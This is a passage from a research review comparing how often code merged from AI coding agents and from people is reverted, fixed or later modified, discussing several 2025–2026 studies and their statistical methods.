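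Studies from before coding agents found revert rates between Gupta's and Kraishan's. Shimagaki and colleagues found that projects reverted 1% to 5% of commits, and Yan and colleagues found 2.53%. Yan's figure is about nine times Gupta's rate for people and less than a quarter of Kraishan's. Gupta's method therefore probably misses most reverts, and Kraishan's probably counts many reverts of other changes.

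Unrelated reverts in the same file could alone produce a rate as high as Kraishan's. Suppose twelve later commits touch the company's export file within 90 days, and one in a hundred of the project's commits is a revert. The chance that at least one of the twelve is a revert is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, and it rises with the number of later commits to the file. That 11% is almost exactly Kraishan's rate for people, yet the original pull request need not have been reverted.

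Gupta's method, by contrast, undercounts reverts because it misses every revert made without GitHub's button. It also allows little time for reverts to happen, since Gupta published the results on 5 May 2026, three weeks after the last merges in the sample. In the projects that Shimagaki and colleagues studied, the median time before a revert ranged from 1 to 35 days. A short follow-up could therefore miss about half of the reverts in a project where they come slowly, but it is unlikely to miss nine out of ten.

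Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a revert. Yan and colleagues included reversals of a single file, while GitHub's revert button reverses a whole pull request. The older studies also count commits rather than pull requests, and a pull request may contain several commits.

Khosravani and Mockus report that 0.90% to 1.6% of people's commits were reverted, which is closer to the older sources' figures than what the other two sources on agents report. This agreement is reassuring but hard to interpret, because they do not state how they identified reverts or how long they followed each commit.

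Kraishan's 6.1% should therefore not be read as the share of Codex's changes that projects undid, and Gupta's 0.12% is better treated as a minimum. If projects still revert 1% to 5% of people's changes, as they did before agents, and revert most agents' changes 0.5 to 1.3 times as often, the true rate for most agents would be between 0.5% and 6.5%.

### How agents compare with people

Dividing each agent's revert rate by the rate for people in the same study removes much of the effect of differences in method between studies. A value below 1 means projects reverted the agent's changes less often than people's changes.

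| Agent | Gupta | Kraishan | Khosravani and Mockus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | 0.44 | 0.53 | |
| Claude Code | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Cursor | 1.25 | 0.99 | |
| GitHub Copilot | | 1.09 | |
| Devin | 1.29 | 1.26 | |
| Aider | | | 0.18 |
| OpenHands | | | 1.34 |

Kraishan and Gupta found nearly the same ratios for Codex and Devin despite using very different data and methods. Kraishan used popular public projects from 2025, while Gupta used data from a company's customers in 2026, by which time the agents had changed. Gupta's method misses reverts, and Kraishan's counts unrelated ones. Such different errors are unlikely to produce such similar ratios by chance.

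For Devin, though, Gupta's ratio depends on nine extra reverts, so its closeness to Kraishan's may be luck. The results for Claude Code and Cursor look less consistent across the studies, but those samples are also too small to show a real disagreement. Kraishan's uncertainty range for Claude Code easily includes Gupta's 0.66, and neither study reliably shows a difference between Cursor and people.

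Gupta's data give stronger evidence for Codex than Kraishan's, even though Kraishan's confidence interval is narrow. In Kraishan's data, the total for people's pull requests is 11.5%. If projects actually reverted 5% of them, the top of the range from 2016, about 7% would have to be flagged because of unrelated reverts to reach that total. But Codex's total is only 6.1%, including any reverts of its own changes, so unrelated reverts must have been rarer in the files that Codex edited, even if no project ever reverted a Codex change. With the 2.53% rate that Yan and colleagues found, the share flagged because of unrelated reverts would be about 9%, which would make the discrepancy larger.

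This reasoning would fail if projects reverted more than about 6% of people's pull requests, which is possible because the older rates are per commit. Otherwise, much of Kraishan's gap between Codex and people is due to the projects and files involved. A likely reason is that fewer of the follow-up commits in the files Codex had changed had revert-style messages, as one would expect in projects that prefer to fix faults without reverting. Less activity in those files does not explain the gap, because they had slightly more follow-up commits than the files people had changed.

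Khosravani and Mockus avoid this problem by comparing agents' commits with people's commits in the same projects. Their ratios still range from 0.18 for Aider to 1.34 for OpenHands. They suggest that OpenHands does worse because developers often use it in new projects, where experimental commits are common. But the human commits come from those same projects, so this explanation works only if OpenHands gets more of the experimental work. Aider's ratio may be low because developers discard many bad changes on their own computers before sharing them, which keeps those changes out of the public history.

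### What task choice could explain

None of these studies assigned tasks at random. Microsoft reviewed ten months of pull requests by Copilot's coding agent and cautions that people kept complex work that needed judgement for themselves and gave the agent more bounded tasks. An agent's low revert rate may therefore reflect better code or easier tasks. Gupta found that agents' pull requests were no smaller than people's but raises the same concern, because developers may be more likely to write risky changes by hand.

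Claude Code and people did different mixes of work even within the projects that use the agent. Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix keywords in 55.4% of the agent's commits in those projects and 41.8% of people's. The revert ratios do not adjust for this difference, and comparing work within one project does not remove it.

Codex had a lower revert rate than Devin or Copilot, even though reviewers filtered its pull requests the least. We would expect the opposite if revert rates differed because strict reviewers reject an agent's worst changes before they can be merged. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects in AIDev merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 53.8% of Devin's and 43.0% of Copilot's. The projects took a median of less than an hour to decide on Codex's pull requests, compared with 9 hours for Devin's and 13 for Copilot's.

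Codex's low revert rate has at least two possible explanations. Its changes may have been good, or easy enough to check at a glance. Alternatively, many may have gone into projects where one person requests the change, merges it and seldom looks at it again, so faults could go unnoticed and never be reverted. Kraishan found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's.

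Pull request size does not explain the difference in revert rates between Codex and Devin. In Kraishan's data, Codex's pull requests had a median of 63 changed lines, Devin's 61, and people's 52. Claude Code's were far larger, with a median of 495 lines, but its revert rate was close to people's.

### What unmarked AI help could explain

The human groups almost certainly contain some AI-written code. By April 2026, 27.6% of the merged pull requests in Gupta's data had a mark of full AI authorship, up from 0.86% in February 2025. Gupta suspects that AI also helped write many of the rest, since so many developers now use an editor with AI built in. Gupta would not be surprised if the "human" pull requests were nearly as AI-generated as the others.

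If this hidden AI work resembles marked AI work, it makes the two groups more alike and pulls every ratio towards 1. Suppose half of Gupta's human pull requests were really unmarked Codex work, with Codex's rate of 1.19 reverts per 1,000. The other half would then need a rate of 4.25 to produce the recorded average of 2.72. The true ratio of Codex's rate to the human rate would be 0.28 instead of 0.44, so Codex's advantage would be larger than recorded.

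Unmarked AI-assisted changes, which are counted as human work, could give agents a false advantage over people only if they are reverted more often than changes people write without AI. This might happen if developers mark the changes an agent finished by itself but not the difficult ones that took them and the agent several attempts. Nobody has measured the revert rate of unmarked AI changes, so how much they distort the comparison is unknown.

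Developers in the groups may also undo changes differently. Someone who does most of their work through an agent may ask it to undo a mistake instead of using GitHub's revert button. Gupta's method would then miss more reverts of agents' work than of people's. This could lower the ratios for Codex and Claude, but it would not explain Devin's high rate.

Devin's reverts also match the faults that reviewers find less well than any other agent's. Devin had the most reverts and the most churn, but Greptile's own reviewer flagged only 0.038 critical problems per 10,000 merged lines in its work, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 0.099 in people's. It also flagged fewer ordinary bugs, at 1.47 against 1.94. Gupta tentatively suggests, without data to confirm it, that Devin sometimes completed the wrong task, which a search for coding errors would not catch but a project would still revert.

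## How often do merged agent changes need a fix, and who writes it?

A project that fixes faulty changes instead of reverting them will have a low revert rate however many faults it merges. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore looked for follow-up fixes, and could verify one within 30 days for 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests. In the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's. Several studies that use other methods find that agents' changes need no more repair than people's, or less. Researchers also disagree about whether people or agents write the fixes.

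### Finding and checking the fixes

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues took 6,774 merged agent pull requests from AIDev and compared them with 5,044 merged human ones, all from projects with at least 500 stars. For each, they searched for later pull requests that passed four filters:

1. The project merged the later pull request in the same repository within 30 days.
2. AIDev's task label classes it as a fix.
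3. It edits at least one file that the original pull request changed.
4. At least one shared file is something other than boilerplate, such as a changelog, which nearly every pull request edits.

A pull request that passes all four is a candidate fix. In the CSV export example, a pull request that restores the old date format in the settings file is a candidate, but so is one that corrects a mail server's address in the same file.

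To separate direct fixes from other follow-up changes, two of the researchers independently read 50 pairs, each with an agent's pull request and a candidate fix. They labelled a candidate a direct fix only if it repaired wrong or incomplete behaviour that the original had introduced or left behind, not if it just extended or tidied the agent's code. They agreed on 45 of the 50 pairs (Cohen's kappa 0.77).

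A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the remaining 2,510 pairs for agents and 2,206 for people. To check its labels, one researcher labelled 100 new pairs, half from each group. In each group, the researcher agreed with 27 of the 30 pairs that the model had labelled direct fixes, a precision of 90%. Equal precision matters because wrongly labelling more pairs as direct fixes for agents than for people could create a difference that did not exist.

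The check is less informative about fixes that the model missed. Each sample contained only 20 pairs that the model had rejected, but about 2,300 agent pairs were rejected in the full data. If 5% of those were fixes, the study would have missed about 115, compared with the 263 it found.

### Most candidates are not fixes

Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 1,032 (22.9%) had a candidate fix, but only 203 (4.5%) had a verified one. Adjusting for the model's precision lowers the verified rate to 4.1%. About four in five pull requests with a candidate fix had no verified one, because the candidates fixed something else in files the agent had also edited.

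Counting by shared files therefore overstates the number of repairs about fivefold, even when it includes only pull requests labelled as fixes. A measure that counts every later edit to a file, such as Gupta's churn, probably includes even more unrelated work.

Matching fixes to merged changes by shared files is more useful for comparing agents with people than for estimating how often either group's changes need a fix. Over the period when both groups can be compared, reading the candidate fixes cut the rate from 20.9% to 3.68% for agents and from 14.7% to 2.34% for people. Both rates fell by more than 80%, so the agents' rate stayed higher.

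The verified rate is also incomplete because the search misses fixes that are in other files, take longer than 30 days, are inside pull requests with another label, or are committed without a pull request. It may also miss some reverts, since a pull request labelled as a revert would fail the second filter.

Codex had the highest verified fix rate of the agents, at 5.5%, followed by Cursor (5.2%), Devin (3.7%), Copilot (3.5%) and Claude Code (3.2%, or two of 63 pull requests). Codex had fewer reverts than Devin but a higher fix rate, possibly because projects that use Codex prefer repairs to reverts. The agents' pull requests come from different months and projects, so these rates can't be used to rank the agents by quality.

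### Comparison with people's changes

The human data end on 28 June 2025, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues applied the same cut-off to both groups. As with reverts, the odds in the table are the number of pull requests with a fix divided by the number without one.

| Author | With a fix | Without a fix | Rate | Odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agents | 74 | 1,938 | 3.68% | 0.038 |
| People | 95 | 3,968 | 2.34% | 0.024 |

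The odds of needing a fix were about 1.6 times as high for agents' merged pull requests as for people's. This odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, 1.57, because fixes are rare in both groups. Agents' pull requests needed about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merges than people's did.

To avoid mixing projects with different habits, the researchers used the Mantel–Haenszel method, which compares agents with people only inside the same repository. In each repository, let *a* and *b* be the agents' pull requests with and without a fix, *c* and *d* the people's, and *n* the total. The combined odds ratio is then:

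```text
sum of (a × d ÷ n) over all repositories
----------------------------------------
sum of (b × c ÷ n) over all repositories
```

Across the 218 repositories with both agent and human pull requests, the odds ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the true difference in odds could be anywhere from slight to more than double. For candidate fixes, the odds ratio was 1.41. The gap between agents and people appeared on the first day, and in both groups half of the fixes seen within 30 days came in the first week.

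The cut-off also leaves only four pull requests by Cursor and no verified fixes for Copilot, so this is mostly a comparison of Codex and Devin with people.

A more serious concern is that the human data may be missing many fixes. The researchers drew the later pull requests from the same two sets they were comparing. The human set contains 5,044 pull requests from about six months, or roughly six for each of the study's 891 repositories. Popular projects usually merge far more than that, so the set is probably only a sample, and the researchers could not count a fix outside it.

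Fixes by people that are missing from the data would distort the comparison, because people wrote 89.1% of the verified fixes to people's pull requests but only 27.4% of those to agents'. If the data contain only half of the fixes that people wrote, adding the other half would increase the fixes to people's work by 89% and those to agents' work by 27%. The odds ratio would then fall from 1.62 to about 1.1, and if the data contain less than half, it could fall below 1. This calculation is rough, but it makes the 1.62 estimate much less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

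### What predicted a fix

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested whether any of four measures available at merge time predicted which agent pull requests would need a verified fix: the time under review, the number of commits, the amount of code changed after the first version, and the number of review items.

Across all projects, pull requests that later needed a fix were much like those that didn't. They had slightly shorter reviews and fewer review items, and the number of commits did not differ between the two groups.

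Within individual repositories, however, the number of commits was the clearest predictor. When two pull requests changed the same number of files, the one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a fix. Few pull requests differ that much. On the researchers' scale, having three commits instead of one corresponds to about 1.7 times the odds. A tenfold increase in review items was associated with 2.4 times the odds, and a tenfold increase in later code changes with 1.3 times. Review time had no significant effect.

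The result for review items thus reverses in comparisons within a single project. This is probably because projects with light review let more faults through, while within any project the difficult changes attract the most discussion. A pull request with many commits was probably also hard to get right, and the extra commits are a sign of that difficulty, not its cause.

### Why other studies find fewer fixes

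The census by Khosravani and Mockus seems to contradict the higher fix rate. They took the share of people's bug fixes that came right after an agent's commit to the same file and divided it by the agent's share of all the project's commits. If Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits, its commits would come right before about 30% of the fixes by chance, for a ratio of 1. The actual ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

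One possible explanation is that the census counts only fixes by people. In the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the same agent wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests, and the census would leave all of these out. We can estimate the effect by applying the human shares of fixes to the odds ratio:

```text
1.62 × 27.4% ÷ 89.1% = 0.50
```

Agents' changes are fixed 1.6 times as often as people's overall, but about half as often when only fixes written by people are counted. The lower figure is within the census's range. It doesn't depend much on how complete the human data are, because missing human fixes would lower the counts for agents' and people's changes in the same proportion. The two studies may therefore agree that people fix agents' changes about half as often as they fix one another's. They would then seem to disagree because only one of them counts fixes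 made by agents.

The match could still be a coincidence. Claude Code accounts for only two of the verified fixes, and OpenHands and Aider are not in the pull request data. The commits missing from the census also make its ratios less reliable.

Leaving out agents' fixes cannot explain every result that favours agents, though. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number by people, and reports no restriction on who wrote the fixes. It finds bug fixes by keyword and uses SZZ to trace them back to earlier commits. In each of four successive periods of development, a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's contained a commit that SZZ identified as the source of a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and its size was negligible even then. But SZZ cannot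 trace a fix that only adds lines, so if agents leave out necessary code more often than people do, this method would miss part of the difference.

Files that agents create also receive fewer fixes. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people during the same period in the same 100 repositories. The study excluded Codex because it does not sign its commits. By 31 January 2026, the agents' files had received 181 bug-fix commits (0.36 per file) and the people's files had received 284 (0.56 per file).

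Sawada and colleagues warn that this need not mean the agents' files were better. Developers may avoid code that they find hard to understand, or the software may seldom run it. New features made up 21.8% of later commits to agents' files, compared with 15.1% for people's files, and some of these may have added something the agent had left out. If a developer adds missing column headings with the message "Add headers to export", an automatic classifier could easily label the commit a new feature rather than a fix. The classifier in the study had a precision of about 78%, so some of its other labels were also wrong.

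By contrast, Xia and Miller, who followed individual lines through later commits, found more corrective maintenance of agents' code than of people's. The evidence does not settle whether agents' changes need more repair overall. There is more consistent evidence that people repair agents' changes less often than they repair other people's.

### Do agents repair their own changes?

The same agent that wrote the original pull request also wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes. Copilot wrote 95.0% of the 40 verified fixes to its own pull requests, Devin 72.7% of 88 and Codex 59.2% of 125. "The same agent" here means the same product, and a developer may well have noticed the fault and asked the agent to repair it.

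Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents also did most of the work on the fixes they opened, making an average of 87.4% of the commits in each pull request. This figure excludes Codex, whose commits are usually not marked as its own. Agents made every commit in 76.4% of these fixes, compared with 54.1% of agents' merged pull requests in general.

In two other studies, people made most of the later commits. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83.2% of the 1,543 later commits to files that agents had created. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the 2,070 commits that modified or deleted lines that agents' pull requests had added.

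| Study | What it counts | By people | By agents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes to agents' pull requests within 30 days | 27.4% | 72.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Follow-up pull requests that modify Devin's lines within 30 days | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | The same for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | All commits that modify agents' lines, over at least five months | 87.7% | 12.3% |
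| Sawada and colleagues | All later commits to files created by agents, over at least six months | 83.2% | 16.8% |

Studies disagree partly because they count different things. Most later changes to an agent's code add features, tidy it or adapt it to something else, so an agent could write most of the fixes even if people made most of the other changes. Results also depend on how long a study follows the code. Devin typically changes its own code again sooner than Copilot does, after a median of 2.8 days compared with 42, so a short study attributes a larger share of the later changes to Devin than a longer one would.

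These differences do not seem large enough to explain the gap. When Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify the commits that modified Devin's code, the models labelled as corrective 14% to 16% of the 88 commits by agents and 23% to 26% of the 529 by people. That is about 13 corrective commits by agents and 130 by people, so agents made only about one in ten of the corrective commits. Their share would be higher in the first 30 days, but probably still far below the 72.7% of verified fixes to its own code that Devin wrote.

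AIDev's limited data on human changes may account for much of the remaining difference. Rahman and colleagues searched the full history of each project's main branch, so they could find repairs by people that were missing from AIDev's human set or never had a pull request. AIDev's human pull requests also stop on 28 June, while its agent pull requests continue to 30 July. If an agent's change from mid-June needed a fix in July, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could have found the fix only if an agent wrote it.

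The estimates that attribute most fixes to people are also biased, because researchers who identify agents from commit authors count unmarked Codex fixes as human work. When Rahman and colleagues also counted co-author lines, the human share fell from 87.7% to 83.7%. That count can still miss Codex fixes, because Codex rarely adds a co-author line. But this bias cannot explain the result for Devin, which normally commits from its own account.

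People therefore appear to do most of the later work on agents' code, probably including most of the repairs. When an agent later changes agent-written code, it is usually the agent that wrote the code. Devin made 85 of the 88 agent commits that modified Devin's code. For the other four agents, the agent that wrote the code made 65 of the 73 agent follow-ups within 30 days.

Agents sometimes change their own merged code to continue unfinished work rather than to fix a mistake. Rahman and colleagues read 20 commits in which Devin modified its own code, and judged that 14 belonged to the original work. Seven continued the same feature or fix, and seven were the next step in a series of similar pull requests. For Copilot, only six of 20 commits belonged to the original work. If a developer merges an export feature early and then asks Devin to add headings, the second pull request completes the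 task, but a reader could also count it as a fix for incomplete behaviour.

### Later changes that cite an agent's pull request

Developers sometimes mention an earlier pull request when they build on or correct it, which links the two more explicitly than a shared file does. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) searched for such references to the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's popular projects. It found 2,010 references, which pointed to 1,412 (4.2%) of those pull requests. People made 95.6% of the references. Agents made the other 88, and 84 of those were to the same agent's earlier work.

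The researchers read all 88 references by agents and a sample of 125 by people. They classed 68% of the agents' references and 41% of the people's as corrective, meaning that the later change fixed, reverted or retired something in the earlier one. Fixes made up 46% of the agents' references and 30% of the people's, while reverts made up 11% and 9%.

The paper's title describes what each group tends to do, but people made far more corrections than agents in total. If the sample is representative, people made nearly 800 corrections (41% of their 1,922 references) and agents made about 60. These totals are approximate because the sample took 25 references for each agent, regardless of how many there were.

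Counting references also misses any repair whose author did not mention the original pull request. Some of the cited pull requests may never have been merged, so the later change could be a second attempt rather than a repair. Many of the references attributed to people were also made with AI assistance. Khemissi and colleagues give the share as 43.4% in one place and 56.6% in another, so it is roughly half either way.

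### Urgent fixes

None of these studies measures how often an agent's change needs a hotfix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verify that a later pull request repaired the earlier one, but they do not record whether the repair was urgent, so correcting a misspelled heading would count the same as correcting a fault that stops every invoice.

Hanna, Zamorano López and colleagues (2026), in *Hot Fixing in the Wild*, separate urgent fixes from ordinary ones. They used three small language models to classify issue reports from AIDev by whether they described an emergency affecting users. They then kept only cases in which someone opened a pull request within 12 hours of the report and closed it within the next 24 hours.

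The number of hotfixes found depended heavily on which model flagged the issues as urgent. Llama 3.2's choices led to 270 urgent pull requests, Phi-4-mini's to 112 and Qwen 2.5's to 37. Four of the researchers checked a fifth of the flagged issues and agreed with all of Qwen's choices but only about half of those by the other two models. Urgent wording was a poor guide. For example, one report that mentioned "many GitHub users" was about a recreational game.

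With Qwen's stricter selection, 30% of hotfixes changed any test files, compared with 54% of ordinary fixes, and projects merged 70% of hotfixes, compared with 45% of ordinary fixes. Hanna and colleagues classify each hotfix by who wrote it and do not trace whose code it repaired, so if a developer urgently restored the date format that an agent had changed, they would record a human hotfix.

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about a related measure called the rework rate. This is the share of deployments (releases of software to its users) that were unplanned and made to fix a bug affecting users. The rate covers a team's whole application and counts deployments instead of code changes, so a rise after a team adopts agents would not show whose code caused the extra repairs.

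## How long do lines written by agents last, and what ends them?

Most later changes to merged code are neither reverts nor fixes, so some researchers follow every added line until someone modifies or deletes it. Two studies compare agents' and people's lines in the same repositories this way, and neither finds clear evidence that agents' lines are modified or deleted sooner. However, one of them finds that bug fixes modify or delete agents' lines at about 1.5 times the rate of people's lines.

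### Churn and the "disposable code" hypothesis

Worries about short-lived AI code began with GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. In *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) analysed 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023, when Copilot mostly suggested code as a developer typed. They define churn as the share of lines pushed to a repository that developers revert, delete or substantially revise within two weeks. Churn was 3.3% in 2020, 3.6% in 2021, 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023, and they projected 7.1% for 2024.

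Churn seems to have grown more slowly than that. GitClear's talk slides, *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), put it at 3.3% in 2022 and 5.1% in 2025. The older report had 4.0% for 2022, so the two series are not strictly comparable. In LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), GitClear's chief executive, William Harding, discussed a newer analysis of 623 million code changes and said that churn had increased "only somewhat".

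None of these yearly figures separates lines written by AI from lines written by people. Harding and Kloster instead compared churn with rough estimates of how common Copilot was (0% in 2021, 5% to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023). The correlation was 0.98, but almost any two quantities that rise over the same three years will correlate strongly.

*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used records of who used AI tools across 2,172 developer-weeks in late 2025. Regular users churned 87 lines a week and non-users 9, which Harding reports as a 9.4-fold difference. Regular users also produced about 4.2 times as much work, so their churn relative to output was about 2.2 times as high. These figures compare developers rather than AI-written and human-written lines, and Harding suspects that heavy users are more often senior engineers or work at startups, where teams prototype quickly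 with or without AI.

GitClear also measures a line's age from when a developer pushes it, which may be before the merge. Suppose the agent pushes its CSV export on Monday, the developer has it rewrite twenty lines on Tuesday, and the company merges the result on Wednesday. The original twenty lines count as churn although they never reached the main code. Harding thinks senior developers do a lot of this rewriting before review.

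Figures like these led to what Rahman and colleagues call the "disposable code" hypothesis, that projects merge agents' code quickly and discard it soon afterwards. Testing it requires knowing who wrote each line and how long the line lasted after the merge.

### Survival analysis with ten lines

The percentage of lines that nobody has modified by the end of the study is a misleading measure of how long lines last, because some lines have had much less time to change than others. Suppose an agent adds ten lines to the export in two pull requests. The company merges six lines 100 days before the study ends and the other four 30 days before it ends. The table counts days from the date each line was merged.

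| Day after merge | Unmodified lines still followed | Lines modified | Lines whose follow-up ends | Estimated survival |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 10 | 2 (one from each pull request) | 0 | 80% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 30 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 70% |
| 60 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 52.5% |

Nobody modified six of the ten lines, so we know only that three of them lasted at least 30 days and the other three at least 100. Statisticians call all six lines censored. If we say that 60% of the lines survived 100 days, we assume that the three newer lines would have lasted that long. If we leave those three out, we get three out of seven, or 43%, but we ignore that they survived at least 30 days.

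The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each line for as long as the study followed it. Each time somebody modifies a line, the method works out what share of the lines still under observation survived that moment, and multiplies these shares together:

```text
S(t) = product of (1 − d ÷ n) over every modification time up to t
```

Here *d* is the number of lines modified at that time and *n* is the number still followed and unmodified just before it. For the ten lines, the result at day 60 is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/8) × (1 − 1/4) = 0.525. The modification on day 60 counts as one line in four because the three newer lines were followed only until day 30. The method assumes that those lines would have been modified at the same rate as the others, which is less certain if a newer version of the agent wrote them.

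To compare agents with people, researchers use the hazard, which is the rate at which lines that have lasted until a given moment are modified at that moment. The hazard ratio divides the agents' hazard by the people's. Most studies estimate it with a Cox model:

```text
hazard of a line = baseline hazard × exp(b × agent + adjustments)
```

The variable *agent* is 1 for an agent's line and 0 for a person's, and exp(*b*) is the hazard ratio. The adjustments account for other differences, such as pull request size. In a stratified model, each repository has its own baseline, so the model compares agents' lines only with people's lines in the same repository.

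A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that, at any given time, the agents' surviving lines are changed at a 20% lower rate than people's, not that 20% fewer of them change in the end. If the ratio stays constant, the share of agents' lines that last to a given day equals the share of people's lines that do, raised to the power of 0.8. When half of the people's lines have lasted, so have about 57% of the agents' (0.5^0.8).

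### The first three weeks

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found that people's code lasted slightly longer than agents'. They collected 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025, opened by people and by Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules. They measured survival on a much smaller sample of 1,560 commits for each agent and 1,560 for people. They took the first commit from each merged pull request, or the second for Copilot, whose first is usually an empty placeholder, and checked whether the added lines were still there after three days, one week and three weeks.

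Nearly half of human commits still had all their added lines after three days. The share was lower for every agent at all three checks, but the differences were small. Popescu and colleagues report them as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen agent commit survives better than a randomly chosen human commit, minus the chance that it survives worse. It ranged from −0.05 to −0.14, where 0 means no difference and −1 means the human commit always survives better. Agents' commits also had more churn and more deleted lines, with deltas of about 0.04 to 0.29.

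Agents may do worse on this measure partly because they make larger changes. A commit counts as surviving only if every line does. If each line had an independent 99% chance of lasting, a ten-line commit would survive 90% of the time and a hundred-line commit only 37%. The median pull request in the dataset changed 376 lines when Claude Code wrote it and about 60 when a person did, although Codex's pull requests were no larger than people's.

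The agents and people also worked in different projects. About 75% of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of people's. Popescu and colleagues balanced their sample by popularity but did not compare agents with people within the same repository. They also chose commits from before the review, so code corrected at a reviewer's request could count as not surviving, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

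### Longer follow-up in the same repositories

Rahman and colleagues tracked lines of code for at least five months and compared agents' lines with people's lines in the same repository. Their revised paper, from November 2026, covers 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories. They group Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as supervised assistants, because a developer usually starts the task and reviews the result.

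| Who added the lines | Hazard ratio | Modified within 14 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 1 | 9.6% |
| Supervised assistants | 0.76 | 8.3% |
| Devin | 0.95 | 12.0% |
| All agents | 0.83 | |

The result for supervised assistants mostly reflects Copilot and Codex, since Cursor and Claude Code contributed fewer than 50 pull requests each. It also depends on weighting every pull request equally, which keeps a few huge ones from dominating the result. Without this weighting, the difference between agents and people is not statistically significant.

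Rahman and colleagues found that the gap between agents' and people's code was smallest soon after the merge and then grew, the opposite of the pattern disposable code would show. The hazard ratio for agents relative to people was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 after that. A two-week measure like GitClear's would have shown almost no difference. Kraishan counted follow-up commits over 90 days and likewise found no agent with more churn than people.

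Devin's lines changed more often than people's in the first two weeks, but there was no clear difference over the whole period. The difference between Devin and the supervised assistants may have more to do with when projects used them than with how they work. The median merge date was 9 April 2025 for pull requests by people and Devin, and 18 June for those by supervised assistants. When Rahman and colleagues looked only at pull requests merged after mid-May, Devin's lines also lasted longer than people's.

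About a quarter of the agents' overall advantage comes from which files they add code to. Supervised assistants put 35.6% of their lines in test files, compared with 24.1% for people, and lines in test files tend to go longer before they are changed.

Ownership might account for some of the rest, but Rahman and colleagues explain its effect differently in the two versions of their paper. In the first, they suggested that agents' code lasts because it lacks a clear owner and developers hesitate to edit code they did not write. In the revised version, they conjecture that a developer who starts a task and reviews the result feels responsible for it, so the code needs fewer changes later. They did not measure ownership in either version.

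The first version of Rahman and colleagues' paper, from January 2026, covered 210,184 lines in 201 repositories and reported that agents' code survives significantly longer, with a hazard ratio of 0.84 (confidence interval 0.83 to 0.85). The revised ratio is almost the same, but they now conclude only that agents' lines are not modified sooner, and that longer survival "holds only in part".

Rahman and colleagues also changed their view of why lines are modified. In the first version of their paper, bug fixes and other corrections made up 26.3% of the modifications to agents' lines and 23.0% of those to people's. In the revised version, the reasons are much the same for both groups. The researchers caution against reading these shares as defect rates, because they come from keywords in commit messages and were not checked by hand.

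The file that contains a line seems to matter more than the line's content. Rahman and colleagues trained a model on the words in agents' files to predict which files somebody would later modify. Given one modified and one unmodified file, it ranked the modified one higher about 70% of the time. A simpler model that used only the file's size and recent changes did so 78% of the time. Predicting which individual lines would change was harder still, and ranking lines by length worked as well as the model. An agent's line in a file that the team edits every week will probably change soon, even if it is good.

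### What ends agents' lines

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, give the most detailed account of why lines are later modified or deleted. They followed commits merged between May 2025 and May 2026 in 182 public repositories where both agents and people were regularly active. For each modified or deleted line, they identified the commit responsible and classified its purpose with a set of rules, using a language model for unclear cases. One author labelled 100 commits by hand and agreed closely with the classifier (Cohen's kappa 0.94).

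Overall, agents' lines ended at about the same rate as people's. The hazard ratio was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.45, so the rate for agents' lines could plausibly have been anywhere from 15% lower to 45% higher. Results varied widely between projects, with agents' lines lasting much longer than people's in some and much less time in others.

By the end of the study, 75.8% of agents' lines had survived, compared with 65.6% of people's, but agents' lines were younger on average, so there had been less time for anyone to change them. The hazard ratio adjusts for this age difference and for differences between repositories and types of file.

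Agents and people differed more clearly in what ended their lines. Corrective maintenance (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) ended agents' lines at 1.49 times the rate of people's (1.05 to 2.12). Bug fixes account for most of this. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had ended 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

A line can end only once, which complicates such comparisons. If a developer deletes a faulty line while tidying the file, no later bug fix can end it. In the Cox model behind the 1.49, Xia and Miller stop following a line when something other than a correction ends it. They also fitted a Fine–Gray model, which keeps such lines in the count and so compares the share of all lines that each cause ends. The Fine–Gray ratio for corrective maintenance was 1.46, almost the same. The table gives the Fine–Gray results for the main purposes.

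| Purpose of the commit that ended the line | Agents relative to people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bug fix | 1.45 | 1.02 to 2.07 |
| Revert | 1.39 | 0.55 to 3.49 |
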